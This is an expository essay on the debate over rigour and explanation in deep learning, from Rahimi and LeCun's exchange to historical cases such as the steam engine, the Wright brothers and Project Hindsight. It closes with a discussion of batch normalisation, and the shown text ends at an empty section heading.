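The difficulty comes from the matrix A, which Rahimi and Recht chose to have a condition number of 10²⁰, so it stretches inputs 10²⁰ times more in one direction than in another. In their notebook, *Gradient Descent Doesn't Find a Local Minimum in a Two Layer Linear Net*, the loss falls by a few orders of magnitude but does not reach zero. A shortage of data was not the reason, since the curves looked much the same when they minimised the expected loss over all possible inputs instead of the loss on a sample.

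A version with one weight per layer shows how this can happen. Call the weights a and b, and suppose the network should learn to multiply its input by s. The loss is ½(ab − s)². At each step, gradient descent with learning rate η changes a by −η(ab − s)b and b by −η(ab − s)a. If a and b are equal and close to the solution, each step multiplies the remaining error, ab − s, by about

1 − 2ηs.

With η = 0.1 and s = 1, the error halves about every three steps. With s = 10⁻⁵, halving takes about 350,000 steps. A badly conditioned matrix is roughly like solving both problems at once with a single learning rate. Raising the rate would speed up the weak direction, but any rate above 1 would make the error in the strong direction grow.

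The second layer causes the trouble. With a single weight w and a loss of ½(w − s)², each step multiplies the error by 1 − η, whatever the value of s. Rahimi and Recht also tried the Levenberg–Marquardt method, which estimates how small changes in both matrices affect the product W₁W₂ and then solves for a good pair of changes. It can therefore take much larger steps in the weak directions, and it did not get stuck.

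The demonstration shows that a loss curve can flatten out even though a perfect solution exists and more data would not help. A flat curve therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has learned all it can. But the example was extreme. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so a factor 10²⁰ times smaller than another is almost indistinguishable from zero. After a colleague questioned the number, Rahimi and Recht reported in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that a condition number of 10⁵ gave similar behaviour.

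Whether the failure matters in practice is less clear. In the one-weight example, a network that ignored the weak direction would have a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1 for ignoring the strong direction. According to lecture slides from the University of Toronto, slow progress in such a direction isn't necessarily bad, because the harm depends on how much of the signal lies there. The demonstration can't show how much lies there in real networks, since Rahimi and Recht chose the target themselves.

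It also doesn't follow that engineers should replace gradient descent. Rahimi and Recht pointed out that practitioners adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them. An optimiser that reaches a lower training error faster can then give a worse test error. Hooker had described the same kind of adjustment between algorithms and benchmarks. This adjustment may make the standard method look better than it is, but it also means that changing one part of a working system can make the whole system worse.

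Another example in the speech was a colleague's network that had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. It turned out that the new rounding had changed one setting of Adam, a popular optimiser, from 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht acknowledged that this was a software bug, not a weakness of the algorithm. They stood by two other cases, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions.

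### LeCun's reply

LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, agreed that understanding is a good thing but called inventing new methods, "and yes, new tricks", another important goal. LeCun wrote that inventions had almost always come before the theory of how they worked, and gave the steam engine and the telescope among the examples. LeCun's explanation was that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. If that is right, engineers who went ahead without a theory of deep learning made it more likely that theorists would work on one.

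LeCun's other argument came from the history of the field. The loss of a neural network is not convex (it isn't shaped like a single bowl), and nobody could prove that training would reach a good solution. Networks often worked well anyway, but according to LeCun, researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. In the same reply, LeCun disparaged "1957-style random feature methods". The paper that had just won the award was about random features.

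This history is a good reason not to reject a method just because nobody has a theory of it. It is weaker evidence about what held neural networks back, since they also lacked the data and computing power that later made them successful. Rahimi also had not proposed giving up neural networks. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering* (2017), a blog post from the same week, praises LeCun's points about the roles of tricks, evidence and theory but finds that he mostly argued against things Rahimi hadn't said.

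Some of the confusion came from the speech itself, in which Rahimi spoke fondly of the "rigor police" of earlier conferences and named four researchers known for their high standards. Rahimi and Recht explained in the addendum that they had meant an inner voice asking whether an explanation gets to the bottom of the matter, and that they did not want theorists to police the field. The speech had also used batch normalisation as an example of a poorly understood technique, and they regretted that Rahimi, from stage fright, had left out a sentence admiring how well it works in practice.

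### Where they agreed

LeCun had told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning instead of complaining that others didn't. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi answered that a small group had found it hard to make progress and that his speech was a plea for help. He thought that more mathematics for its own sake would not be enough, and that the main problem was teaching. Experienced people like LeCun had good intuitions from running many experiments, but newcomers saw only whole models, and the process looked like magic to them. Rahimi asked the experts to pass on what they knew through "simple experiments, simple theorems", and agreed that alchemical methods were important because they solve immediate problems.

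Course notes from the University of Toronto give the kind of advice Rahimi had in mind. They tell students who see a neural network do something odd to ask whether it also happens in linear regression, where they can often work out the answer exactly. *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* (2018), which appeared a few months after the speech, gives a simple theorem about networks without activation functions, like the one in Rahimi's demonstration. Extra layers don't let such a network represent anything new, so any difference they make must come from training. They change the steps gradient descent takes, which can sometimes speed training up, though in Rahimi's example a second layer slowed it down.

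LeCun agreed about teaching and welcomed simple, general theorems, but Synced reports that he suspected there might be no simple theorems specific to neural networks. Physicists know the equations for fluid flow and for three bodies moving under gravity, yet have no general formula that solves either. The comparison is a fair warning against expecting a neat theory, but not an argument against simple experiments. Physicists have learned a lot about fluids by studying special cases and taking measurements in wind tunnels.

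They still differed about how to judge the field's present state. LeCun considered a working method an achievement even if the theory came decades later, and he compared blaming engineers for the delay to criticising James Watt for not being Carnot, who later studied the theory of heat engines. Rahimi and Recht said they didn't want the field to slow down, but they called "because it worked" a justification of last resort. LeCun never answered their point about health care and elections. Someone can accept that inventions usually precede theories and still want more than a good track record before an invention is used in a hospital.

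In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with LeCun about practical goals, because someone who needs the keys should search where they are likely to be. But he argued that someone who wants to understand the terrain can sensibly start where it is easiest to see and then bring light to other places. On this view, Rahimi's small network is a reasonable place to begin even though it has no practical use. Theorists who begin there still need evidence that real networks behave the same way.

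### The demands of 2018

The argument continued the following year, and other engineers took Rahimi's side. François Chollet, also at Google, complained of "cargo-cult practices", meaning habits that people copy without knowing whether they do anything. Hutson (2018), in *Has artificial intelligence become alchemy?*, reported that Rahimi was now more specific in his requests. He wanted researchers to run ablations and to break scores down by type of example, to find out whether a gain on one type comes with a loss on another. Recht recommended reducing hard problems to toy ones, as physicists do.

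Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, listed four bad habits in the field's papers and took several of the examples from their own work:

- Authors present speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalisation credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift", which they never defined precisely enough to test, and later papers repeated this as fact.
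- They don't find out where an improvement comes from. A paper may propose several changes when only one of them helps, or when the real cause is more careful tuning of the hyperparameters.
- They use mathematics to impress. An experienced colleague once told Lipton that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers like them.
- They choose misleading words. "Reading comprehension", once a grand ambition of AI, came to mean accurate predictions on particular datasets.

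The second habit had already led researchers to mistake the effects of tuning for advances in design. Several papers had credited new designs for better language models, but when other researchers tuned all the models equally well, the LSTM scored best, though its design had hardly changed since 1997. Hooker had warned in 1995 that nobody could say how much tuning was fair in a competition, and had suggested varying the settings and studying their effects.

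Lipton and Steinhardt asked authors to report what worked and why, not just how well it worked. They suggested that authors test an explanation by asking whether they would rely on it to make a prediction or to get a system working. They also suggested that reviewers ask whether they might have accepted a paper if its authors had done a worse job. For example, a reviewer impressed by three new ideas should consider that an ablation might have shown that only one of them mattered.

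Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts objected that high standards could slow the field down. The 2012 paper that made deep networks famous for recognising images introduced several techniques without ablations, and some of the techniques later proved unnecessary. But the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worthwhile. Other readers suggested that some researchers could invent methods while others worked out why the methods succeeded. Lipton and Steinhardt accepted that there should be exceptions, but replied that meeting the standards often takes only a few extra days, and that careful studies of how to train networks had contributed to the field's success.

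### Theorems, careful measurement and explanations

Much of the dispute arose because people used the word "rigour" for three different things: theorems, better experiments and explanations. A paper can provide any one of these without the others. LeCun thought Rahimi was demanding theorems. Rahimi and Recht said better experiments were the most important part of rigour, and they wanted those experiments to produce explanations.

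The paper that introduced Adam contained a theorem that the optimiser converges when the loss is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex, so the theorem did little to explain why Adam works so well on networks. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, although Adam still worked in practice.

Careful measurement can correct a mistake without explaining why a method works. The researchers who retuned the LSTM showed that newer designs deserved less credit than they had received, but not why an LSTM learns language as well as it does. Lipton and Steinhardt wrote that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method.

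An explanation needs evidence but may not need a theorem. Hooker's study of branching rules made predictions with a mathematical model and checked them with experiments, which was enough to reject one explanation and support another. The internal covariate shift explanation had neither, so people could keep repeating it for years.

The demands also differ in how hard they are to meet. A researcher with enough computing power can often run an ablation in a few days, and engineers have their own reason to run one, since they can use it to find which parts of a method they can drop. Explanations can take much longer than the invention or the measurement. Lyu and colleagues offered their account of the gated layer six years after Shazeer introduced it. LeCun may also be right that some of the theorems people would like do not exist.

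## Does the history of technology show that engineering comes before theory?

LeCun listed the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as inventions that came before their theories. Simon and colleagues use two of these, the steam engine and the aeroplane, to argue for a theory of deep learning, because thermodynamics and aerodynamics went on to explain much more than the machines that had prompted them. The two sides hardly disagree about the dates. Whether engineering came first depends on whether "theory" means the partial knowledge an inventor started with or the full account that somebody worked out later.

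### The steam engine

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first widely used steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, then a jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down. Nobody had a correct theory of heat yet, but scholars had known since the 1640s that air has weight. In 1690 Denis Papin had moved a piston in a small model by condensing steam beneath it. Historians disagree about how much of this Newcomen knew.

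James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, repaired a model of Newcomen's engine in the winter of 1763–64 and noticed how quickly it ran out of steam. He found by measurement that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which was cooled with cold water at every stroke. He also found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of cold water to boiling. Joseph Black, a professor at the university, could explain this. Water absorbs a large amount of heat when it turns into steam, without getting hotter, and releases it when the steam condenses. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. He later denied that Black's theory had given him the idea, but said he had learned from Black how to reason and experiment.

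Watt therefore had good measurements and some new science, but no theory of how much work an engine could get out of a given amount of heat. Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, supplied the core of one in 1824. Carnot imagined an ideal engine and argued that no other engine working between the same two temperatures could do better. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

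1 − T_c/T_h,

where T_h is the temperature of the boiler and T_c that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. Raising the boiler to 180 °C lifts it to 31%. Carnot believed, wrongly, that heat is a fluid that an engine never uses up. Rudolf Clausius and Lord Kelvin corrected the argument around 1850, which Drucker, in *Technology, Science, Culture*, puts at seventy-five years after Watt's engine.

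Engineers in Cornwall had already found by trial that high-pressure steam saved coal, so here Carnot explained a known advantage. The theory was more useful for machines that did not yet exist. Kelvin used it in 1852 to describe a heat pump, which warms a building by running a heat engine in reverse. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine as close as possible to Carnot's ideal. He had to give up much of the plan, but the engine he tested in 1897 turned about a quarter of its fuel's energy into work, a much larger share than the steam engines of the time did.

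Shapere (1998), in *What We Have Learned, Science & Technology*, expects closer study to modify but not overturn the claim that technology came first in the case of the steam engine, since the engine clearly inspired a great deal of science. That seems fair, because the engine came before thermodynamics but after the discovery of atmospheric pressure, and Watt improved it by finding out how it wasted steam.

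### What the boiler explosions showed

Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, gives an example of the harm that building without understanding can cause. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A committee of the House of Commons recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron.

All three recommendations came from practical experience, seven years before Carnot's book. Thermodynamics would not have added much to them, because knowing how much work heat can do doesn't help an inspector judge whether an iron plate is about to crack.

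Research into why boilers burst was more useful. In the 1830s, after many steamboat explosions, the US government paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia. One popular idea was that water touching red-hot iron broke down and released hydrogen, which exploded. The experiments counted against this and pointed to ordinary causes, such as excessive pressure and weak metal. This was explanatory research, but it dealt with one kind of failure and did not need a general theory of heat.

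### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

By 1900, people designing gliders could calculate lift from an equation:

L = k V² A C_L.

Here L is the lift in pounds, V the speed in miles per hour, A the area of the wing in square feet, and C_L a number that depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind. The constant k converts speed into pressure. Its accepted value, 0.005, came from a table that the engineer John Smeaton published in 1759. For C_L, designers could use measurements by the German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal.

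Wilbur and Orville Wright used these figures for their 1901 glider, which produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They worked out from their own measurements that k was nearer 0.0033, so using the accepted value overstated lift by about 50%. This error explained only part of the shortfall.

In the autumn of 1901 the Wrights built a wind tunnel, a wooden box six feet long, and tested small metal wings in it, carefully measuring nearly fifty of them. One of their instruments balanced the lift of a model wing against the pressure of the same wind on flat plates. The wind speed and k affect both sides equally, so the brothers could find C_L without knowing either. Lilienthal's figures were roughly right for the wing he had tested, but the Wrights had applied them to a wing of a different shape. The tests also showed that a long, narrow wing lifts better than a short, broad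 one of the same area. The Wrights' 1902 glider had longer, narrower wings and performed much as they expected. They made their first powered flights in December 1903.

LeCun is right that the Wrights flew without an adequate theory of lift. The best mathematical theory of fluids at the time implied that a body moving steadily through an ideal fluid would meet no resistance. The Wrights measured the advantage of long, narrow wings about seventeen years before Ludwig Prandtl's wing theory, published in 1918 and 1919, explained it. Aerodynamics then led to better aircraft and, as Simon and colleagues add, to a better understanding of how birds fly.

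But the Wrights succeeded by finding a wrong number in an equation and measuring the effects of a wing's shape separately, not by building one aeroplane after another until one flew. Hooker wanted the same kind of controlled test for algorithms.

### Propeller tests without a full theory

Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer who became a historian, examined a later case in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University. No theory could yet accurately predict a propeller's performance from its shape, so they made wooden models, each three feet across, that differed in features such as blade width and pitch, which is roughly the angle at which the blades cut the air. They measured each model's thrust, and the effort needed to turn it, at a range of speeds.

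Vincenti calls this method parameter variation. An engineer changes the features of a device, or the conditions it works in, one after another and records how well it performs. Smeaton had used it on model water wheels in the 1750s. It needs no explanation of the results, but Durand and Lesley did need some theory to apply measurements from small models to full-sized propellers. If T is the thrust, ρ the density of the air, n the number of turns per second, D the diameter and V the forward speed, then for propellers of the same shape

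T/(ρn²D⁴) = f(V/(nD)).

The equation follows from the units of its quantities if the air's viscosity and compressibility don't matter much. It means two propellers of the same shape behave alike when V/(nD) is the same for both. For example, a three-foot model turning 30 times a second in a wind of 60 feet per second matches a nine-foot propeller turning 25 times a second at 150 feet per second. The large one produces about 56 times the thrust. Theory alone doesn't supply the function f, so Durand and Lesley had to measure it for each shape.

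Designers could use the resulting charts to choose a propeller, though the charts did not explain why one shape was better than another. Vincenti concludes that parameter variation lets engineers design things when they have no usable theory. Deep learning researchers do something similar when they train small networks with many different hyperparameters, or fit a scaling law to small models to plan a large one.

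Such knowledge is reliable within the tested range. Propellers lose efficiency when their blade tips approach the speed of sound, and tests on slow-turning models don't reveal this. An explanation of where the thrust comes from can show which conditions the charts don't cover.

### The telescope and radio

Dutch spectacle makers were selling telescopes by 1608, almost thirty years before anyone in Europe published the law of refraction. But optics was already many centuries old, and in 1611 Johannes Kepler explained how a telescope's two lenses work together. This led him to a new design with a different eyepiece, which astronomers later adopted. Theory also did some harm, because Isaac Newton wrongly concluded that lenses would always surround images with coloured fringes. English lens makers did not show how to remove most of the colour until the eighteenth century.

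LeCun says that radio came before information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. But radio came after the theory of electromagnetic waves. James Clerk Maxwell predicted the waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced them in the 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi sent messages with them in the 1890s. Marconi later achieved a result that physicists could not yet explain. In 1901 he reported a signal from across the Atlantic, although physicists expected radio waves to travel in straight lines and miss a receiver so far beyond the horizon. A year later, others suggested that a layer high in the atmosphere reflects the waves.

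*Technology development* (1983) presents the steam engine and the computer as products of many small steps, and the transistor as a breakthrough, a relatively rare kind of advance that often depends on new knowledge from another field. A few famous cases can't show how common each pattern is. In the 1960s, two US government agencies tried to find out by counting.

### Project Hindsight

The US Department of Defense had spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963, and wanted to know how much of that research had been used in weapons. Chalmers Sherwin, a physicist at the department, and Raymond Isenson, the army colonel who directed the project, published early results in the journal *Science* in 1967. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering published the full account, *Project HINDSIGHT*, in 1969.

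The sample was 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar, a cargo aircraft and a night-vision scope. Teams of scientists and engineers looked for what was new in each one compared with older equipment that did a similar job. They asked the designers where each new idea had come from, interviewed the people the designers named, and continued until they reached the originator. They called each new idea, together with the work that first tested it, an Event. They recorded 710 Events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

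Sherwin and Isenson counted an Event as science if it consisted of mathematics, theory about nature, or experiments to test such theory. Technology included new materials, trials of untried ways to perform a function, and measurements that a designer needed. By this count, 91% of the 710 Events were technology and 9% were science. They attributed only 0.3%, or about two Events, to undirected science, in which researchers choose their own questions and report to other scientists.

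Most of the useful science was what Isenson called "mop-up" work. Engineers were already using a technology with some success but didn't understand in detail how it worked. Scientists then studied it, which helped the engineers do more with it. Difficulty in extracting information from radar signals led to research on filters, which led to much better radars. Noisy propellers led to research on how bubbles form in water, which helped designers make quieter torpedoes.

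The teams also found that many technological advances needed no new scientific idea, but that nearly all depended on new data about materials or devices such as the transistor. Durand and Lesley's charts contain this kind of data.

### TRACES

The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the undirected research in American universities, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It covers five innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memories), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation (a technique for studying molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas).

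The investigators sorted the events behind each innovation into nonmission research, mission-oriented research, and development and application. Nonmission research is done for knowledge, without special regard for its use, while mission-oriented research is done for a specific application before anyone has built a prototype. About 70% of the events were nonmission research. The history of ferrites, for instance, begins with work on the chemistry of crystals in 1895 and includes later work on ceramics, telephone equipment and the theory of magnetism. Computer makers used the materials in the early 1950s.

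### Why the two counts disagree

Hindsight left out anything from before 1945 and anything the older equipment already used. Some results of undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon, so Hindsight would have missed many of them. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and found that 20 years before an innovation, scientists had completed about 70% of the nonmission research behind it but only 38% of the mission-oriented research.

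A rough calculation shows that this can't be the whole explanation. Of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were nonmission research, and about 21 of those took place in the last 20 years before the innovation. Even if the other 30 events all fell within those 20 years, nonmission research would make up 21 of 51, or 41%. If only the last ten years were counted, its share would still be at least a quarter, compared with Hindsight's figure of 0.3% for undirected science.

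Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the two studies examined. Hindsight compared new weapons with older ones, so it mostly measured what goes into improving an existing kind of machine. TRACES examined new technologies and stopped when each first appeared, so it left out the later engineering that made them cheaper and better. Similarly, a study of Watt's engine that began with Newcomen's would count the separate condenser, while a study of Newcomen's engine that went back to the 1640s would count the discovery of atmospheric pressure.

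The two studies also defined their categories differently. An experiment that demonstrated a new material counted as technology in Hindsight but might have counted as nonmission research in TRACES if nobody had a particular product in mind. In TRACES, separate teams classified the events for each innovation, without detailed common rules. Lane (2023), in *Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, accuses the National Science Foundation of using unscientific studies to discredit the Defense Department's results. The five innovations in TRACES are too few to represent technology in general, but Hindsight's sample was not random either, and each agency obtained a result that favoured the kind of research it funded.

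Counting also gives every Event the same weight. A transistor and a better missile launcher each count as one or a few Events, although electronics in many of the weapons depended on the transistor. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that older science was indispensable. If the teams had counted each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, they would have found far more uses than Events. Isenson also thought it very unlikely that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing about wave mechanics or electrons in solids.

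### Understanding and use as separate aims

Both studies assumed that research lies somewhere on a line between pure science and practical work. Stokes (1997), in *Pasteur's Quadrant*, rejected this picture, which he traced to a 1945 report by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had led American war research. Stokes instead asked whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher is thinking about how people might use it. The answers are independent, so there are four categories, three of which he named after Niels Bohr, Louis Pasteur and Thomas Edison.

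| Seeks understanding? | Considers use? | Stokes's example | An example from deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Explaining, out of curiosity, an effect seen only in small laboratory networks |
| Yes | Yes | Pasteur's work on microbes, which also helped brewers and doctors | Qiu and colleagues' search for a better attention gate and for the reason it works |
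| No | Yes | Edison's work on electric lighting | Shazeer's comparison of gated layers |
| No | No | Birdwatching | Collecting odd replies from one chatbot |

Hindsight's "mop-up" research belongs with Pasteur's because it sought to understand a device in order to improve it. Carnot's book belongs there too, since he wanted better engines and found a principle that applies to every heat engine. Such work has no obvious place on a single line between pure and practical research, so two careful people could classify it differently.

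One weakness of the scheme is that it sorts research by motive. Lyu and colleagues explained why a widely used gate speeds up training, and they could have done so out of curiosity, to help design a better gate, or both. Motives also change during a project. *Pasteur's Quadrant*, an essay on Stokes's book, describes how the research behind the transistor cycled rapidly between basic and applied work.

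According to *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes did not recommend that everyone work as Pasteur did, and did not rank Pasteur's kind of research above Bohr's or Edison's. Maxwell's work supports Stokes's view, because it led to radio, which Maxwell was not trying to invent.

### What the order of events can show

In the cases on LeCun's list, a working device often came before a full theory of it, but that doesn't show that the explanations were unnecessary. Kepler, Diesel and the designers of better radars all used an explanation of an existing device to design a new one.

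Histories of successful inventions also miss one of the main benefits of explanation, which is to show people what not to try. Inventors spent centuries on perpetual-motion machines, and thermodynamics explains why all those machines failed. Neither Hindsight nor TRACES could have counted the effort this explanation has saved, because both started from things that worked.

The dates also don't show that explanation should wait. The long delay between the steam engine and thermodynamics is a poor guide to how long a theory of deep learning will take, since a researcher can often test an idea on a small network within days. LeCun expected theorists to follow once a technology mattered in practice, and deep learning has mattered in practice for years.

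## How far has deep learning advanced without explanations?

Deep learning is better evidence than the steam engine of how far engineers can get without a theory, because most of its recent history survives in papers, code and benchmark scores. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet competition for labelling photographs. By 2026, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, AI systems could solve research-level problems in mathematics. Engineers made this progress even though theorists had still not explained why such large networks generalise so well. Their success supports the view that a field can advance by trying many things, keeping what scores best and adding computing power.

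### Improvement by selection

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) credits deep learning's progress more to research habits than to neural networks themselves. Machine learning researchers came to share datasets, publish code that anyone could rerun, and compete in challenges that each had a fixed task, a measure of success and a public ranking. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, calls the result "frictionless reproducibility".

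Someone who hears about a better result can download the code, rerun it within minutes, change one part and see whether the score goes up. If it does, other people copy the change and build on it. Nobody needs to know why the change helped. For thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, farmers improved their crops in much the same way, by replanting seed from the best plants.

Donoho argues that the process needs all three habits of sharing data, sharing code and working on a common task. In the million-dollar Netflix Challenge, which ended in 2009, competitors had a common dataset and score, but most did not share their code, so others could not build on it. Clinical researchers often have to keep patients' records private, which stops outsiders from rerunning their work. Scientists who share data and code but have no common task may learn a lot, but they have no single number to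 improve.

Donoho suggests that other methods would have improved as much as neural networks did if they had attracted the same money and effort. Nobody can test this directly, but in earlier decades challenges brought large gains in recognising faces, fingerprints and speech with quite different techniques.

Researchers keep the methods that score well, including any that do so by luck. If a model labels 80% of 10,000 test images correctly, the standard error of that figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000), or 0.4 percentage points. If a hundred equally good models made independent errors, the highest-scoring one would appear about one percentage point better than it really was. Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the real effect is smaller, but researchers have tested far more than a hundred models on the popular benchmarks. Donoho accepts that a set of random tweaks can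 win a close contest, and relies on other researchers to discover this when they try to build on the winning model.

People may also choose a method because it is convenient. Donoho describes how Seurat, a program for analysing data from single cells, spread so fast that a biologist felt obliged to use it. Donoho thought people chose Seurat over competing programs mainly because it was easy to adopt and drew attractive plots.

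### Computing power instead of built-in knowledge

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), makes a different argument for engineering. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claims that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human insight into the task.

Many chess programmers had tried to build an understanding of the game into their programs, but the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About twenty years later, programs beat champions at Go by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, some entrants used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, but lost to statistical methods that did much more computation. Researchers in computer vision once wrote programs to look for edges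 and simple shapes, but later replaced them with neural networks.

In each case, according to Sutton, built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off, and a breakthrough later comes from search or learning on a larger scale. This happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while researchers plan as if they will always have the same amount. If the price of computation halves every two years, a fixed budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. An insight that makes a program twice as efficient then saves only a two-year wait.

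But Sutton's examples concern building knowledge about chess, speech or images into programs. Knowing why gradient descent finds good solutions is knowledge about learning itself, so someone can accept the bitter lesson and still want to understand the general methods it recommends. The lesson does weaken one reason for seeking explanations, the hope that insight into a particular task will give a lasting advantage over greater computing power.

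Donoho objects that clever ideas have often mattered more than cheap hardware. The fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, cut the number of operations for a signal with n samples from about n² to about n log n. With a million samples, it needs roughly 50,000 times fewer operations. Sutton could reply that this algorithm is the kind of general method he favours.

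Donoho's other objection is that the returns from scale are very poor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how the loss of small Transformers falls as training computation grows. Excluding the part that no amount of training can remove, the loss fell in proportion to computation raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, halving this reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much computation.

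Donoho concluded in 2023 that brute-force scaling was unlikely to bring as much progress in the next decade as it had in the last. So far the forecast looks wrong. Companies have kept increasing their spending on computation, and their systems have kept improving quickly. Some of the newer gains come from models that reason for longer before they answer, which also takes more computation.

### Batch normalisation

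Engineers can also keep using a method after its explanation has failed. The best-known example is batch normalisation, which *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced to make deep networks train faster.

During training, a network usually processes its examples in small groups, or batches. For each neuron, batch normalisation takes the values xᵢ that the examples in the batch produce, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

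x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε), and then yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β.

Here σ² is the variance of the values in the batch and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four examples give the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The network learns γ and β along with its weights, and these can undo the normalisation if that lowers the loss. After training, the network uses a fixed mean and variance, so that its output for one image doesn't depend on the others in the batch.

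Normalisation also makes a neuron insensitive to the overall size of its weights. If all the weights double, the values before normalisation double, as do their mean and standard deviation, so the normalised values stay the same. A high learning rate is therefore less likely to make the weights and gradients grow out of control.

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, one of the best image classifiers of the time, using ImageNet photographs.

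| Network | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original Inception | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With a learning rate 5 times higher and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| With a learning rate 30 times higher and the same other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The 14-fold speed-up that made the method famous is the difference between the first and third rows. Batch normalisation alone cut the number of steps by a little more than half. The other changes included removing dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, and shuffling the examples more thoroughly, which by itself raised accuracy by about a percentage point. Still, the higher learning rate depended on batch normalisation, because the original network's parameters grew without limit when it was trained at five times its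 usual learning rate. A combination of six normalised networks then beat the best published result on ImageNet, with an error rate of 4.8% when an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the top five guesses.

Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the speed-up to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When the earlier layers of a network update their weights, the distribution of their outputs changes, so the later layers that take those outputs as inputs have to keep adapting. Normalisation holds the mean and variance of the inputs steady, which should let the later layers learn faster. As evidence, they trained a small network to read handwritten digits and plotted the inputs to one typical neuron. The inputs varied much less during training with batch normalisation than without it.

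This showed that the supposed cause and the effect occurred together in one network, but not that one produced the other.

### Adding noise to test the explanation

A few months after Rahimi's speech, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was plain, one had batch normalisation, and one had batch normalisation followed by random noise. The noise shifted and stretched each neuron's values by amounts that changed at every training step, so the inputs to the noisy network's layers were less stable than those in the plain network.

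If batch normalisation worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have removed its advantage. But the noisy network did almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than the one without it. The experiment is an intervention of the kind Woodward's account requires.

The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so unstable inputs can do harm. But the experiment rules out the explanation that batch normalisation works by preventing them.

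A defender of the original explanation could say that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a definition closer to the idea that each layer has to keep adapting. They took the gradient for a layer's weights before the earlier layers update, G, and after they update, G′, and defined the shift as the size of the difference, ‖G − G′‖. By this measure, networks with batch normalisation often had more internal covariate shift than plain ones. The contrast was especially clear in a 25-layer network that, much like the one in Rahimi's demonstration, had no activation functions and had to learn to multiply its input by a fixed matrix. The plain version had almost no shift. In the normalised version, G and G′ were almost uncorrelated, yet it reached a much lower loss.

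Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope only at the current point. If the slope changes slowly from place to place, the gradient stays accurate over a longer step, and a higher learning rate is safe. Early in training, gradients changed nearly a hundred times less along a step in the normalised network than in the plain one. They also proved, under mild conditions, that adding one normalisation layer makes the loss smoother with respect to that layer's inputs.

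### Where the explanation stands now

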